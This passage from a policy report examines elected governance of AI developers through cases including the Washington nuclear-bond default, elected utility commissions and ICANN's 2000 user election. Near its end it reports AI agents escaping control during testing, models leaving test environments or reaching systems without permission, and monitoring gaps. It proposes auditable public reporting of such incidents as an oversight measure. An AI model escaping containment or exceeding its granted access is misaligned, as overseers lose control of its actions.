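Most voters had little reason to object to a cost that had not yet reached their bills. When it did arrive, through Bonneville's charges for the first three plants, it came quickly. Bonneville raised its wholesale rates four times between December 1979 and November 1983, by 107%, 61%, 54% and 22%:

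new rate ÷ old rate = 2.07 × 1.61 × 1.54 × 1.22 ≈ 6.3

The Supply System's managers had known more about costs than they told outsiders. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the sale of bonds and shares, later investigated. According to its *Staff Report on the Investigation in the Matter of Transactions* (1988), the managers kept budgets "tight but attainable". Their own analysis gave the budget adopted in the summer of 1980 a 20% chance of being enough, but they did not tell investors this when they sold bonds for Plants 4 and 5 that July. In November 1980 a quick internal review found that costs had risen by another $4.4 billion. The managing director rejected that figure and adopted an increase of $1.38 billion. The Supply System never published the higher figure, though it was much closer to the $7.8 billion increase that followed in May.

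A committee represented the 88 utilities, but it took little part in important decisions during the early years. In October 1980 its members asked for a study of slowing or stopping the two plants, but they agreed to keep their doubts private because investors might stop lending. Elected directors of an AI developer could easily face the same problem. If they said publicly that a model looked dangerous, they might lose the money needed to make it safer, so even conscientious directors might choose not to tell the people who elected them.

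### Outside directors, an angry electorate and a default

Washington's legislature responded before the voters did. Its *Joint Operating Agencies, Nuclear Power Plants* (1981), which the governor signed on 14 May, gave most of the control over construction to a new 11-member executive board. The existing directors chose seven members from among themselves and had to appoint the other four from outside. The outside members had to be experts in building or running nuclear plants, or leading figures in business, finance or science, and could not be connected with Bonneville or any electric utility in the region. The law also required independent auditors who reported directly to the executive board. The legislators wanted the board to resemble that of a large private company as far as possible.

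The original directors still made the final decision on building or selling a plant, and they approved the annual budget. But the outside directors and auditors addressed an important weakness, since the old board had relied almost entirely on managers' figures. These changes came too late for Plants 4 and 5. Within two weeks of the governor's signature, managers recommended halting work on both, as the Supply System could no longer borrow enough to continue. Plant 4 was then about 16% complete and Plant 5 about 11%.

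A group called Don't Bankrupt Washington sponsored an initiative requiring a public vote before anyone financed a large new power plant, and voters passed it by a wide margin in November 1981. The Northwest Power and Conservation Council attributes the result more to anger at mismanagement than to opposition to nuclear power, which fits what happened in Sacramento eight years later. Voters could stop future borrowing, but the Supply System had already sold $2.25 billion of bonds for the two plants, and it abandoned both in January 1982.

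The default followed from a June 1983 ruling by the Washington Supreme Court that the state's public utilities had never had the legal power to promise payment for plants they didn't own and might never use. According to Financial History (2022), the utilities then withheld the next interest payment. In August the Supply System defaulted on the whole $2.25 billion, then the largest default of its kind in American history. Bondholders eventually recovered about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*.

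The utilities' customers therefore escaped most of the cost of Plants 4 and 5, and investors paid it instead. Many of those investors were ordinary savers who had bought into funds that held the bonds. Customers still had to pay for the other three plants, only one of which ever ran. In November 2019 Bonneville still owed $6.7 billion on those three, including $2.3 billion for the two unfinished ones. Lenders might likewise be wary of an AI developer with a publicly elected board majority, fearing that directors who answered to voters would look for a way out of an unpopular debt.

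The state later let the governor appoint some members of the executive board as well, according to the Washington Public Power Supply System. The agency, now called Energy Northwest, still runs the one plant it completed. In 2013 its chief executive told employees that the plant had entered the best-performing quarter of the industry. This is a much better record than Fort Calhoun's, and the outside directors may have contributed to it. But running one reactor instead of building five would also have made almost any board's job easier.

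### Do public utilities break safety rules more often?

Three cases are too few to show whether public control makes a dangerous technology safer. The best broader evidence is *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016), which compares how often public agencies and private companies broke two federal laws. The paper uses records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011 for the Clean Air Act, and of 4,277 water utilities that each served at least 10,000 people from 2010 to 2013 for the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

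Public and private facilities may differ in ways other than ownership, so Konisky and Teodoro used statistical models to compare similar ones. The models accounted for state, year, past violations, and local income, poverty, unemployment and racial makeup. They also accounted for differences such as whether a plant was a major source of pollution and whether a water utility drew on rivers or groundwater.

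| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking any air rule during a year | 9% more likely | Yes |
| Serious air violation during a year | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations in drinking water | 14% more | Yes |
| Failures to test water or report results | 29% more | Yes |
| Any punishment for an air violation | 1% less likely | No |
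| Fine for an air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action over a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The differences are small in absolute terms. About 11% of the power plants and hospitals broke an air rule in a typical year, so a 9% increase means roughly one more facility in every hundred. The evidence on punishment is clear only for fines. When Konisky and Teodoro included every other kind of large polluter, public facilities still broke the air rules slightly more often, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

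The largest difference, in testing and reporting, is probably the most useful for judging safety investment. A utility can exceed a contaminant limit because its river is dirty, but failing to take a sample on time is nearly always management's fault. Sampling is also the kind of cheap, unseen work that SMUD neglected when it left a valve without lubrication for a decade, and that OPPD neglected when it stopped checking the fuel supply to its generators. No study seems to measure directly how much elected boards spend on safety, but this evidence suggests that they may have less trouble with large budgets than with small jobs nobody checks.

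Konisky and Teodoro explain the pattern by arguing that public utilities find it harder to comply with regulation and have less to lose by violating it. A private utility that needs new equipment can usually recover the cost through a formal rate-setting process. A public manager has to persuade politicians or voters to accept higher charges, which makes compliance harder even when the equipment costs the same. If a regulator fines a public water utility, the money comes from the same residents whom the rule protects, and the regulator can't close the utility because those residents need the water. Public bodies also have political allies. When the Endangered Species Act blocked the Tennessee Valley Authority's Tellico Dam, the authority lost in court and then got an exemption from Congress.

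In an earlier study of drinking water, Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec (2008) concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that its detailed results contain several differences and broadly agree with theirs. A more important limit for the question of elected boards is that Konisky and Teodoro's study groups elected and appointed boards together, along with military hospitals and other federal facilities, so it can't show whether elections make compliance better or worse. It also doesn't cover nuclear safety, and in 2010 the NRC refused to treat OPPD leniently. Konisky warned against treating the results as a simple case for privatisation. In Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), he suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

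Only part of this explanation would apply to an AI developer with a publicly elected majority. Under El-Sayed's plan, private investors would keep their shares and therefore bear most of any fine, so a regulator would have less reason to hold back. The company could also raise its prices without asking voters. Under Sanders's bill, half the loss would fall on the public's fund.

The political part of the explanation applies more fully. Elected directors could argue that the company already answered to the public and needed less outside supervision. Legislators from the same party might agree and grant the company exemptions. A state attorney general might also hesitate to sue a company whose directors his own voters had just elected, a concern Rob Bonta did not face when he sued OpenAI. If regulators relaxed because the board was elected, the public could lose the kind of inspector who asked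 OPPD to show that its sandbags would work.

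## State utility commissions: electing the regulator instead of the board

Voters can also elect a company's regulator instead of its board. Ten American states elect their utility commissions, which regulate private power companies in every one of those states except Nebraska, where there are none. The equivalent for AI would be an elected commission with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors.

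El-Sayed's campaign cites utility commissions as a precedent for public directors, but they are a much closer precedent for an elected AI regulator. The evidence on them is also better, because economists have spent decades comparing elected commissions with appointed ones.

### How issue bundling works

Electing a regulator wouldn't obviously change anything. Besley (2002) points out in *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* that the governors who appoint commissioners need consumers' votes too. A governor who wants to be re-elected should therefore pick commissioners who keep bills low, just as voters would.

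Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, explain why this may not happen. Voters have one vote for governor, and it has to cover everything a governor does, a problem known as issue bundling. Most voters decide on bigger issues than electricity regulation, so a governor can ignore their views on it without losing many votes.

Their model has two parties and two issues. The major issue could be public spending, for example, and the minor one is the price of electricity. Most voters are consumers, who want low prices but care more about the major issue. A few are stakeholders in the power company, such as shareholders, who care most about keeping its prices high.

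For illustration, suppose there are 900 consumers and 100 stakeholders, and both groups split evenly between the left and right parties on public spending. Consumers vote only on spending. Stakeholders vote for whichever party favours the power company, and split evenly if both parties take the same side.

| Left party sides with | Right party sides with | Votes for left | Votes for right |
|---|---|---|---|
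| Consumers | Consumers | 500 | 500 |
| Power company | Consumers | 550 | 450 |
| Consumers | Power company | 450 | 550 |
| Power company | Power company | 500 | 500 |

A party gains 50 votes by siding with the company, whatever its rival does. Both parties therefore side with it, and the winner appoints an industry-friendly commissioner, even though 90% of voters would have preferred the opposite.

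If the state instead elects its commissioner separately, electricity is the only issue in that race, so the candidate who sides with consumers wins by 900 votes to 100, even though nobody's opinions have changed. Besley and Coate get much the same pattern when the industry influences politicians with campaign contributions instead of votes, so the result doesn't depend on stakeholders being numerous.

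The argument depends on two conditions. First, electricity must matter less to consumers than other issues, because a governor would have to listen to them if bills became the main topic of an election. Second, voters in the separate race must know which candidate is on their side. If they vote by party instead, other issues will influence this race too.

### From a regulator's sympathies to a price

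The model derives a price from the regulator's sympathies. Let p be the price of electricity and c the marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. Let e be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price rises by 1%. Let L be the weight the regulator puts on the company's profit. If L is 1, the regulator values a dollar of profit as much as a dollar kept by customers. A higher L means more sympathy for the company.

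The regulator looks for the price at which customers' benefit plus L times the profit is as large as possible. Consider a small price rise that takes one dollar from customers. The company receives that dollar but sells slightly less electricity, and loses the margin, p − c, on each lost sale. At the regulator's preferred price, the customers' loss equals the company's weighted gain:

1 = L × (1 − e × (p − c) ÷ p)

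Solving this for p gives the price rule:

p = c ÷ (1 − (1 − 1/L) ÷ e)

Suppose a unit costs 10 cents to supply and e is 1. For simplicity, suppose the company has no fixed costs, so it breaks even at a price of 10 cents.

With L = 1: p = 10 ÷ (1 − 0) = 10 cents

With L = 1.25: p = 10 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 cents

In this example, a regulator who values a dollar of profit a quarter more than a dollar of customers' money sets a price a quarter higher. Households often cut their electricity use by less than the example assumes, which makes the difference larger. If e were 0.5, the second regulator would choose about 16.7 cents.

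A regulator who cared less about profit than about customers would want a price below 10 cents. With L = 0.8, the formula gives 8 cents, and the company would lose 2 cents on every unit. The regulator can't make the company run at a loss, so the price stays at 10. A real utility also has to pay for poles and wires, so its break-even price is higher than its marginal cost. That break-even price limits how much even the most determined elected commissioner can take off a bill.

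### Do elected commissions charge less?

Besley and Coate tested their prediction on 44 states from 1960 to 1997, controlling for national changes from year to year and for each state's power production costs, population and income. Households paid less where voters elected the commission. Besley put the difference at about $60 a year in 1992 prices when describing an earlier version of the paper, which covered 40 states. Elected commissions also passed on far less of any increase in costs.

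The $60 figure is the weaker of the two results. Only six states changed how they chose commissioners in that period, so the estimate comes mostly from comparing some states with others, and states differ in many ways that statistical controls can miss. A state with cheap coal nearby might have low prices for that reason, and might also be more willing to risk an elected commission. The result on cost increases depends on how prices moved within each state when costs changed, which a fixed advantage such as nearby coal can't easily explain.

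Earlier researchers mostly found no difference in prices between states with elected regulators and states with appointed ones. Besley quotes a 1984 review of their work by Kenneth Costello, who concluded that the choice "probably makes little difference to the average ratepayer". Those studies typically compared states in a single year, so they had less data than a study covering 38 years.

Research from the 1990s found that telephone rates in 1985 were lower in states with elected commissions, and that the market value of life insurers doing business in California fell sharply when voters there chose to elect their insurance commissioner, presumably because investors expected lower profits. In another study from that decade, John Formby and two colleagues found that electric companies under elected commissions had worse bond ratings between 1979 and 1983, meaning that rating agencies thought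 them less likely to repay their debts. Worse ratings are consistent with lower prices, but they also raise a company's interest payments, and customers eventually cover some of that.

Heern (2023), in *Who's controlling our energy future?*, calls the research on this question "extensive and inconclusive". He cites studies in which elected commissions set lower rates, others in which they set higher rates because utilities could pay for campaigns, and several that found little effect. On balance, elected commissions probably protect households somewhat when costs are rising, but the evidence that they permanently lower bills is thinner.

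### Low prices and power cuts

A regulator who keeps prices down may also discourage the company from maintaining its network. Economists call the mechanism regulatory holdup. Suppose a utility would bury its power lines for $100 million if it could earn at least 8% a year on the money, and the commission promises 10%. Once the lines are in the ground, the utility can't get its money back by digging them up. The commission could then cut the return to 5%:

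saving for customers = $100 million × (10% − 5%) = $5 million a year

Voters would be pleased, and the lines would keep working. But a utility that expected the commission to break its promise would never have buried them. Everyone might have been better off if the commission had been able to bind itself to that promise.

*Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* (Lim and Yurukoglu, 2018) estimated how much this problem matters for American electricity distribution. It used data from 1990 to 2011 to compare commissions with different shares of Republican members, since the membership of many commissions changes often. Commissions with a larger share of Republicans allowed utilities higher returns. Utilities that expected higher returns invested more and had fewer outages.

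The two economists then built a model of how utilities and regulators respond to each other, and used it to ask what would happen if regulators could make binding promises. Their own summary, Microeconomic Insights' *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, gives the answer. The value of utilities' equipment would rise by about 60%, and outages would fall by 18%. The average American customer was losing about 145 minutes a year:

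145 minutes × 18% ≈ 26 minutes

Having the most conservative regulators would achieve roughly half of this improvement, but it would also increase waste. Utilities lose about 7% of their electricity on the way to customers, and they have little reason to reduce the loss because commissions let them charge customers for nearly all the power they buy. Commissions with more Republicans seem to have monitored these losses less closely, and their utilities lost more electricity. A good regulator would need to supervise utilities carefully as well as allow them generous returns.

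Lim and Yurukoglu compared political parties and did not test whether elected commissions lead to less investment than appointed ones. It would be reasonable to expect less investment if elected commissioners allow lower returns, but that is an inference from two separate sets of findings.

The only direct evidence seems to be a count of power interruptions between 1984 and 1997, which Besley reports from the earlier version of his paper with Coate. States with elected commissions had more interruptions. Besley calls this merely suggestive, and it may be even weaker evidence than that, because Alabama, Georgia, Louisiana and Mississippi all elect their commissions and are prone to hurricanes. Weather also distorts comparisons of reliability between public and private utilities.

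Utilities have long believed that regulators close to voters are bad for investment. In the early twentieth century, many cities regulated their own gas and electric companies, and the companies lobbied for state commissions to take over. Besley cites the economic historian Werner Troesken, who found that gas companies expected state officials to be more sympathetic than local ones. In his view the change helped towns, because investors became more willing to invest in local gas systems. More recently, legislation has been used to reassure investors. In 2011 Illinois authorised $2.6 billion of investment by Chicago's electricity distributor outside the usual rate-setting process, and investment by the state's utilities then rose relative to that of utilities in neighbouring states.

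An AI regulator probably wouldn't set prices, but it could break promises in a similar way. It might tell developers that they could sell any model with certain expensive safeguards. After one company had spent a year building them, the regulator could block the model anyway because the public mood had changed. The next company would be less willing to spend the money. An elected regulator would be under more pressure to break its word like this than one with a long, fixed term.

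### Who pays for the campaigns

Elections give companies a new way to influence their regulators. *Utility regulators take millions from industries they oversee. What could go wrong?*, an investigation by the environmental news organisation Floodlight, examined donations to 54 commissioners who won office in nine states in the ten years to the end of 2023. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and people connected with them gave about $13.5 million, around 35% of all the money from donations of $250 or more. The renewable energy industry gave 13%.

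The share ranged from 12% in Mississippi to almost 55% in Alabama. Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi ban regulated utilities from giving money directly to commissioners, but executives, lawyers and contractors can still donate. In Arizona, the largest utility gave nearly $4.2 million in 2016 to a political committee, which spent almost exactly that amount supporting the company's preferred candidates.

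Floodlight also looked at how long commissioners stay in office:

| Group | Average time in office |
|---|---|
| All commissioners nationwide | 5.9 years |
| States that elect their commissioners | 7.4 years |
| Elected, with at least 30% of campaign money from fossil fuel and utility interests | 9.2 years |

The money may not be the cause of this apparent entrenchment. Donors like to support likely winners, and a commissioner who has already served two terms is a safe choice. Donations also don't always determine how a commissioner votes. Bob Anthony of Oklahoma got 65% of his contributions from utilities and fossil fuel interests, yet he was the only one of three commissioners to oppose making customers pay for the state's extraordinary gas costs after a 2021 winter storm.

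Jeremy Oden's re-election in Alabama is a bigger problem for Besley and Coate's theory, because it shows how easily other issues can enter a race that should be about a single issue. Oden had received about $1.3 million over 12 years, roughly 80% of his campaign funds, from sources linked to utilities and fossil fuels. His three opponents in the 2022 Republican primary called for cheaper bills and more renewable energy. He ran television adverts in which he carried a shotgun, described himself as a pro-Trump Christian conservative and promised to "shoot down" President Biden's Green New Deal, so even voters who knew nothing about the commission could tell which political side he was on. He came first with 34% and won the runoff.

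### Capture without elections

Appointed commissions have a problem with money too, because companies can donate to the politicians who appoint the commissioners. Van Orden's *Power Play* measures the effect of these donations using the repeal of a 1935 federal law that had barred many electric companies from using corporate funds in political campaigns. Congress repealed the law in 2005 for reasons that had little to do with elections, which makes the repeal a good test. From 2006, those companies could donate directly in the 30 states that allowed corporate contributions, but still not in the other 20.

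Van Orden compared the return on equity that commissions allowed in the two groups of states. This is the rate of profit on shareholders' money, and it is usually the most disputed number in a rate case. He measured how much it changed after 2005 in each group, then took the difference between the two changes. Suppose that it fell from 10.8% to 10.5% where donations became legal and from 10.8% to 10.1% where they stayed illegal (these figures are made up):

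effect = (10.5 − 10.8) − (10.1 − 10.8) = 0.4 percentage points

His actual estimate was also 0.4 points. For a utility with $2 billion of assets, half of them paid for by shareholders, this is worth a good deal of money:

$2 billion × 50% × 0.4% = $4 million a year

The companies' political donations rose by only about $46,000 a year. The two groups of states followed similar paths before 2005, which makes a coincidence less likely. However, utilities that the old law never covered also increased their donations in the same states, so part of the rise may have had another cause. Lim and Yurukoglu had found no link between campaign finance rules and allowed returns, though they did not take the 1935 law into account.

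Van Orden had too few cases to test whether elected commissions resisted this influence better than appointed ones, but he could compare states by whether legislators helped choose commissioners. Allowed returns rose by about 0.5 points where legislators had a role, and he found no effect where they didn't. This supports the idea behind issue bundling, that companies reach appointed regulators through politicians whom voters judge on other matters. It doesn't show that elections would solve the problem, since companies can also spend on commissioners' own campaigns.

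New Mexico stopped electing its commissioners in 2023 and began appointing people with degrees in relevant fields. According to Floodlight, the new commission gave the state's main electric company about a quarter of the increase it asked for and ordered it to return some $115 million to customers. A captured regulator would not have made these decisions. But Mariel Nanasi, who runs a renewable energy group there, preferred the elected commission because campaign records showed whom the company was supporting. The company had spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on the candidates it favoured, who lost in recent elections once voters found out.

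### What elected commissioners respond to

Parinandi and Hitt (2018), in *How Politics Influences the Energy Pricing Decisions of Elected Public Utilities Commissioners*, studied Arizona's elected commission using interviews and records of its decisions. Commissioners favoured consumers more in setting prices when inflation rose and when citizens complained more. The study found no sign that lobbying by the industry or other groups affected rates. The explanation is that voters notice prices and commissioners want to be re-elected.

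This is encouraging evidence against capture, but it comes from one state and doesn't mean that company money is harmless there. Lobbying commissioners over a rate case is different from spending millions to decide who the commissioners are, as Arizona's largest utility did in 2016. Parinandi and Hitt also leave open whether the commissioners were pandering by giving voters what they wanted at the time even if it would hurt them later, such as a price cut that leads to neglected power lines.

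Georgia shows how long voters may take to react. Its elected commission oversaw the construction of two new reactors at Plant Vogtle, which cost $35 billion instead of the $14 billion first forecast. In 2012, according to a newspaper investigation that Floodlight cites, commissioners got 70% of their campaign support from people and companies with a financial interest in their decisions. Over the following decade they approved $3.2 billion in cost overruns. As with the reactors in Washington State, most of the money had been spent before voters felt the effect.

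Lawsuits then prevented Georgia from holding any commission elections after 2020. Meanwhile, the all-Republican commission approved six rate increases in three years, adding $43 a month to the average household's bill (Swartz 2026, *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights*). When elections resumed in November 2025, two Democrats, Peter Hubbard and Alicia Johnson, defeated Republican incumbents. Georgia had no regular race for governor or Congress that year to draw attention away from electricity, so the election was close to the single-issue vote that Besley and Coate had in mind.

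Democrats won a majority on Georgia's commission a year later. Hubbard kept his seat, and Shelia Edwards beat Republican Josh Tolbert, who had more than $3 million in support from pro-industry groups. Outside groups, including climate groups that backed the Democrats, spent over $5 million on the two races. By then Georgia Power, the state's largest electric company, had frozen its basic rates and lowered bills over the summer, but many voters were still angry. Tolbert's defeat suggests that money matters less when an election gets a lot of attention. In the quieter contests of earlier years, often nobody was spending on the other side.

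The 2026 result is harder to interpret than the 2025 result because Democrats did well in Georgia's other statewide races that day. Some of Edwards's voters may simply have been voting for her party. Results in other states are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Blue Wave Trickled Down to Little-Known Utility Commissions* (Krugman, 2026) describes millions of dollars of outside spending on such races and Democratic wins in some Republican states. In Arizona, two Republicans conceded their seats to Democrats, which ended one-party control of the commission (Priest, *Democrats break up all-Republican majority on Corporation Commission*, 2026).

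Data centres for AI were a major issue in Georgia. Newsweek's Tom Sanders (2026), in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait*, reports that in August Georgia Power announced an OpenAI data centre in Savannah that will need about 3,200 megawatts. The company said the deal would take $15 a month off a typical customer's bill but would not explain how, and the public version of the contract is heavily redacted. So voters in Georgia already elect officials with some power over an AI developer, but that power covers the electricity OpenAI uses and what other customers pay for it, not what its models can do.

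### An elected AI regulator

Electing a regulator has some advantages over electing directors. One commission could cover every developer in its territory, so a company that waited for a safety test would not lose customers to a local rival that skipped it. Voters would fill one office or a few, instead of 30 seats on five boards. The regulator would have no duty to shareholders and no stake in the companies' profits. It could also employ full-time inspectors, like those who found the flaw in Fort Calhoun's flood plan.

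A regulator would know less than a director about what happens inside a company, unless the law gave it access to staff, records and unreleased models. It could forbid a release or impose a fine, but it couldn't easily make a company hire better safety researchers or replace a reckless chief executive.

An elected national regulator in the United States would probably require a constitutional amendment, because the Constitution provides for the president, the courts or heads of departments to appoint federal officers. The head of the federal AI safety agency that El-Sayed proposed in December would presumably be an appointee. Appointment would bring back issue bundling, because very few people would choose a president based on one agency's decisions.

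A state could elect its own AI commission, and California would be the obvious place because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there. But California's voters benefit from the industry's jobs and taxes, so the commission might be stricter than a federal appointee about some harms and more lenient where strict rules could drive the companies away.

Elections would also affect who becomes the regulator. Heern collected the backgrounds of 818 utility commissioners who served between 2000 and 2020. Elected commissioners were much more likely to have come purely from elected office, with no experience in utility regulation or the industry. One benefit is that they have no former colleagues at the companies they regulate. Utility regulation changes slowly enough for a newcomer to learn it in office, but AI may change too quickly for that. Heern also cites research finding that laws restricting commissioners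 from later working in the industry reduced such moves, but also led to less expertise and shorter service. This is a reason to expect the same effects from El-Sayed's ban on public directors later working for technology companies. Requiring relevant degrees, as New Mexico does, could help, but an elected AI regulator would depend mainly on the quality of its staff.

A more basic difficulty is that AI isn't a single issue. Voters choosing an AI regulator might care about jobs, children's use of chatbots, copyright, electricity bills or catastrophic accidents, but they would have only one vote. If most of them voted based on jobs, a candidate could side with the industry on catastrophic risk and lose little support, just as a governor can on electricity prices. A separate election would let voters consider AI apart from other national issues, but they might still neglect rare disasters in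 favor of other AI issues. AI companies already spend heavily on elections and would have good reason to concentrate on this one.

Electricity customers also had information that AI users lack. A household in Georgia could see that it was paying $43 a month more, knew which company was charging it, and could find out who had approved the increase, all without understanding how a reactor works. Nobody receives a monthly report on how close an AI developer came to losing control of a model. The public learned only because of a lawsuit that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

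A law could try to supply the missing information by requiring every developer to publish, each quarter and in the same form, how often its models escaped their test environments or gained access to systems without permission. Voters could follow this number roughly as they follow their bills, and a commissioner who let it rise would have to explain why. But the companies would be counting their own failures, and a company with poor monitoring, like OpenAI's during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, would report fewer of them. The regulator would therefore have to audit the monitoring as well as the count. Even an honest count, like the outage index SAIDI, might stay low right up to a very large failure.

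## ICANN and Facebook: two worldwide votes on running a technology

The utility elections were all local or statewide, but two technology organisations have held worldwide votes and then abolished them. In 2000 ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names and addresses, let internet users elect five of its directors. From 2009 to 2012 Facebook let its users vote on changes to its policies.

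### How ICANN's election worked

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) began work in 1998, when the US government was handing the internet's naming system over to a private body. Some companies and users gain and others lose when ICANN decides which new domain endings to create or how to settle a dispute over who owns a name, so the original plan reserved nine of the 19 board seats for ordinary internet users. Technical and business groups chose another nine directors, and ICANN's president held the last seat.

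The Carter Center's *Report on the Global, On-Line, Direct Elections for Five Seats*, by an election observer who had also helped to design the vote, recounts that in November 1999 ICANN's directors wanted users to elect a council, which would then pick the directors. After protests, the board agreed in March 2000 to let users vote directly, but for only five of the nine seats. Members of ICANN's original, unelected board kept the other four.

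ICANN's bylaws required directors from every part of the world, so each of five regions elected one. A committee chosen by the board nominated some of the candidates. Others could get on the ballot if 2% of their region's members, and at least 20 people, endorsed them. No ballot could have more than seven names. An early draft had required endorsements from 10% of members, which critics thought nobody would get.

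Even the 2% endorsement requirement kept people out. Kuo-Wei Wu of Taiwan collected 765 endorsements when ICANN required 768. The NGO and Academic ICANN Study's *ICANN, Legitimacy, and the Public Voice* (2001) calculates that 2% of the region's 38,246 members was 764.92, and found no explanation for the higher figure. The study supported continuing the elections. Researchers and campaigners from several countries wrote it, and three of them had stood in the 2000 election and lost.

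Anyone with an email address and a postal address could register for free. ICANN then mailed each applicant a letter with a PIN. Applicants entered the PIN on ICANN's website to activate their membership, and used it again to vote in the first ten days of October. The letter was the main check that an applicant was a real person. Voters ranked the candidates. If nobody had a majority, the last-placed candidate dropped out and those ballots went to the voters' next choices, but this happened only in North America.

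ICANN had expected 20,000 applicants at most and built its servers to handle about 100 a day. On the busiest day more than 24,000 people registered. The servers kept failing, and an unknown number of people gave up. ICANN published the registrations for each region when they closed, and ICANN's *Final Total of Activated At Large Members* (2000) gives the number who had entered their PINs by the September deadline:

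| Region | Registered | Activated | Voted | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 787 | 315 | 130 | Nii Quaynor |
| Asia and Pacific | 93,782 | 38,246 | 17,745 | Masanobu Katoh |
| Europe | 35,942 | 23,442 | 11,309 | Andy Mueller-Maguhn |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 6,486 | 3,548 | 1,402 | Ivan Moura Campos |
| North America | 21,596 | 10,632 | 3,449 | Karl Auerbach |
| Total | 158,593 | 76,183 | 34,035 | |

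Turnout was about 45% of activated members, which would be remarkable at an electric cooperative. But only people who had already completed two earlier steps could vote. Around 400 million people used the internet at the time:

turnout among all internet users = 34,035 ÷ 400,000,000 ≈ 0.009%

The regional seats also made votes very unequal, as voting by acreage does at the Salt River Project. One ballot in Africa carried as much weight as 136 in Asia and the Pacific. Quaynor won the African seat with about 68 votes, 52% of the 130 cast.

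### Campaigns by country

On 22 May 2000, the Asia and Pacific region had 1,832 of the 16,919 applications (11%), according to figures posted by McCullagh (2000). By the end of July, it had 59% of a much larger total. Japan's registrations rose from 338 to 38,931.

The NGO and Academic ICANN Study traces this surge to a fear that Japan would lose its only seat on the board. An alliance of companies and industry groups, supported by the telecommunications ministry, launched a website explaining in Japanese how to register. Yahoo Japan put a banner on its front page. Many companies in the alliance emailed their employees asking them to register, and later told them whom to vote for. Asia and the Pacific was the only region where members most often said they had heard about the election at work.

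Some employers may have gone further. The ICANN At-Large Study Committee's *Final Report on ICANN At-Large Membership* (2001) quotes a Japanese critic of the campaign, Toshimaru Ogura, who said that an internal document set Hitachi a target of 1,500 registrations, with three for each office and section. The account is second-hand but fits the general pattern.

Chinese registrations rose in response, from 71 on 19 July to 28,732 a week later, apparently after the national internet registry organised a campaign that included a prize draw for a computer. Taiwan's total rose from 71 to 10,780 in the same week. Many of the new Chinese members never activated their memberships, partly because ICANN addressed its letters in the Latin alphabet. The post returned about 10,000 letters worldwide. Katoh, who worked for the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, won 78% of the region's vote.

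Germans registered to vote mainly because of the press. The magazine Der Spiegel ran an online registration campaign, and Germans made up more than half of all European registrations. Mueller-Maguhn, the spokesman of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, won with 52% of the vote.

These campaigns produced most of the turnout, so they were arguably not just a defect. A magazine urging its readers to vote is ordinary politics. An employer telling its staff how to vote is more worrying, but ICANN's rules didn't forbid it, and the Japanese organisers said afterwards that they had checked this. Governments and large companies would have a much stronger reason to campaign this way for a seat on a leading AI developer's board.

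### What the elected directors did

Auerbach, a researcher at the network equipment company Cisco, and Mueller-Maguhn had both got onto the ballot through members' endorsements. They had campaigned as critics of ICANN's leadership and kept criticising it as directors. Auerbach published a diary of board meetings. In 2002 he sued ICANN for access to its corporate records, which managers would show him only on conditions he rejected. A California court ruled in his favour, but it took him most of his term to enforce his right to see the records. An elected director of an AI developer might need the same right.

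Mueller-Maguhn had some success through ordinary board votes. In October 2002 he persuaded the other directors to publish how much each contributor gave to ICANN. The other three elected directors dissented less often, and the five disagreed on the most important question of their term, whether users should elect their successors.

### Why ICANN stopped holding elections

The Carter Center's observer thought ICANN's election was acceptable as an experiment, but found it virtually impossible to judge whether the voter list was free of fraud. One person could register several times using different email addresses, and someone in Asia had apparently registered people in batches. ICANN knew about these weaknesses beforehand. Some people argued that the real safeguard was that too little was at stake for anyone to bother rigging the result.

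ICANN asked its At-Large Study Committee, chaired by Carl Bildt, a former Swedish prime minister, what to do next. The committee concluded that a vote open to anyone with an email address could not be protected from fraud or national capture. It proposed limiting the vote to people who owned a domain name and paid a fee, because they would be easier to identify and would have a direct interest in ICANN's work. These voters would elect six of the 19 directors.

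Hans Klein of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility objected that this would replace an even split between users and industry with one of six to twelve, according to the Berkman Center's *ICANN At Large Study Committee* (2001). The NGO and Academic ICANN Study called for users to elect at least nine directors and rejected a test based on domain names, because a company could buy names in bulk as easily as a cheat could open email accounts. It said the technical failures could be fixed and reported that people in every region broadly accepted the 2000 result. The trade publication CIOL's *ICANN approves controversial reform plan* reported instead that many people saw the election as a failure because of low turnout and accusations of ballot-stuffing.

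ICANN's president, Stuart Lynn, rejected both plans. In his *President's Report* (2002), he argued that there was no global pool of voters and no consistent way to check people's identities. He said that governments, for all their faults, could claim to represent the public better than a few thousand volunteers could. He also complained that arguments about elections had used up much of a small technical organisation's time and money.

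Lynn's point about numbers is hard to answer. His case for preferring governments is weaker, because many of them were not democratic, and the NGO and Academic ICANN Study notes that the committee through which governments advised ICANN met largely in private.

The board settled the question at two meetings. ICANN's *Regular Meeting of the Board Minutes 14 March 2002* (2002) records a resolution that described the voters as "an easily captureable pool of self-selected and largely unverifiable voters". It passed by 14 votes to one, with two abstentions. Auerbach voted against it, Mueller-Maguhn abstained, and Katoh, Campos and Quaynor voted in favour. Campos argued that voting was at best a smokescreen unless users first took part in ICANN's work in other ways. Mueller-Maguhn's proposal to guarantee successors for the elected directors had failed by 12 votes to five. Auerbach (2002), in *Diary*,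 complained that the public had not seen the resolutions beforehand and that directors had received most of them only hours earlier.

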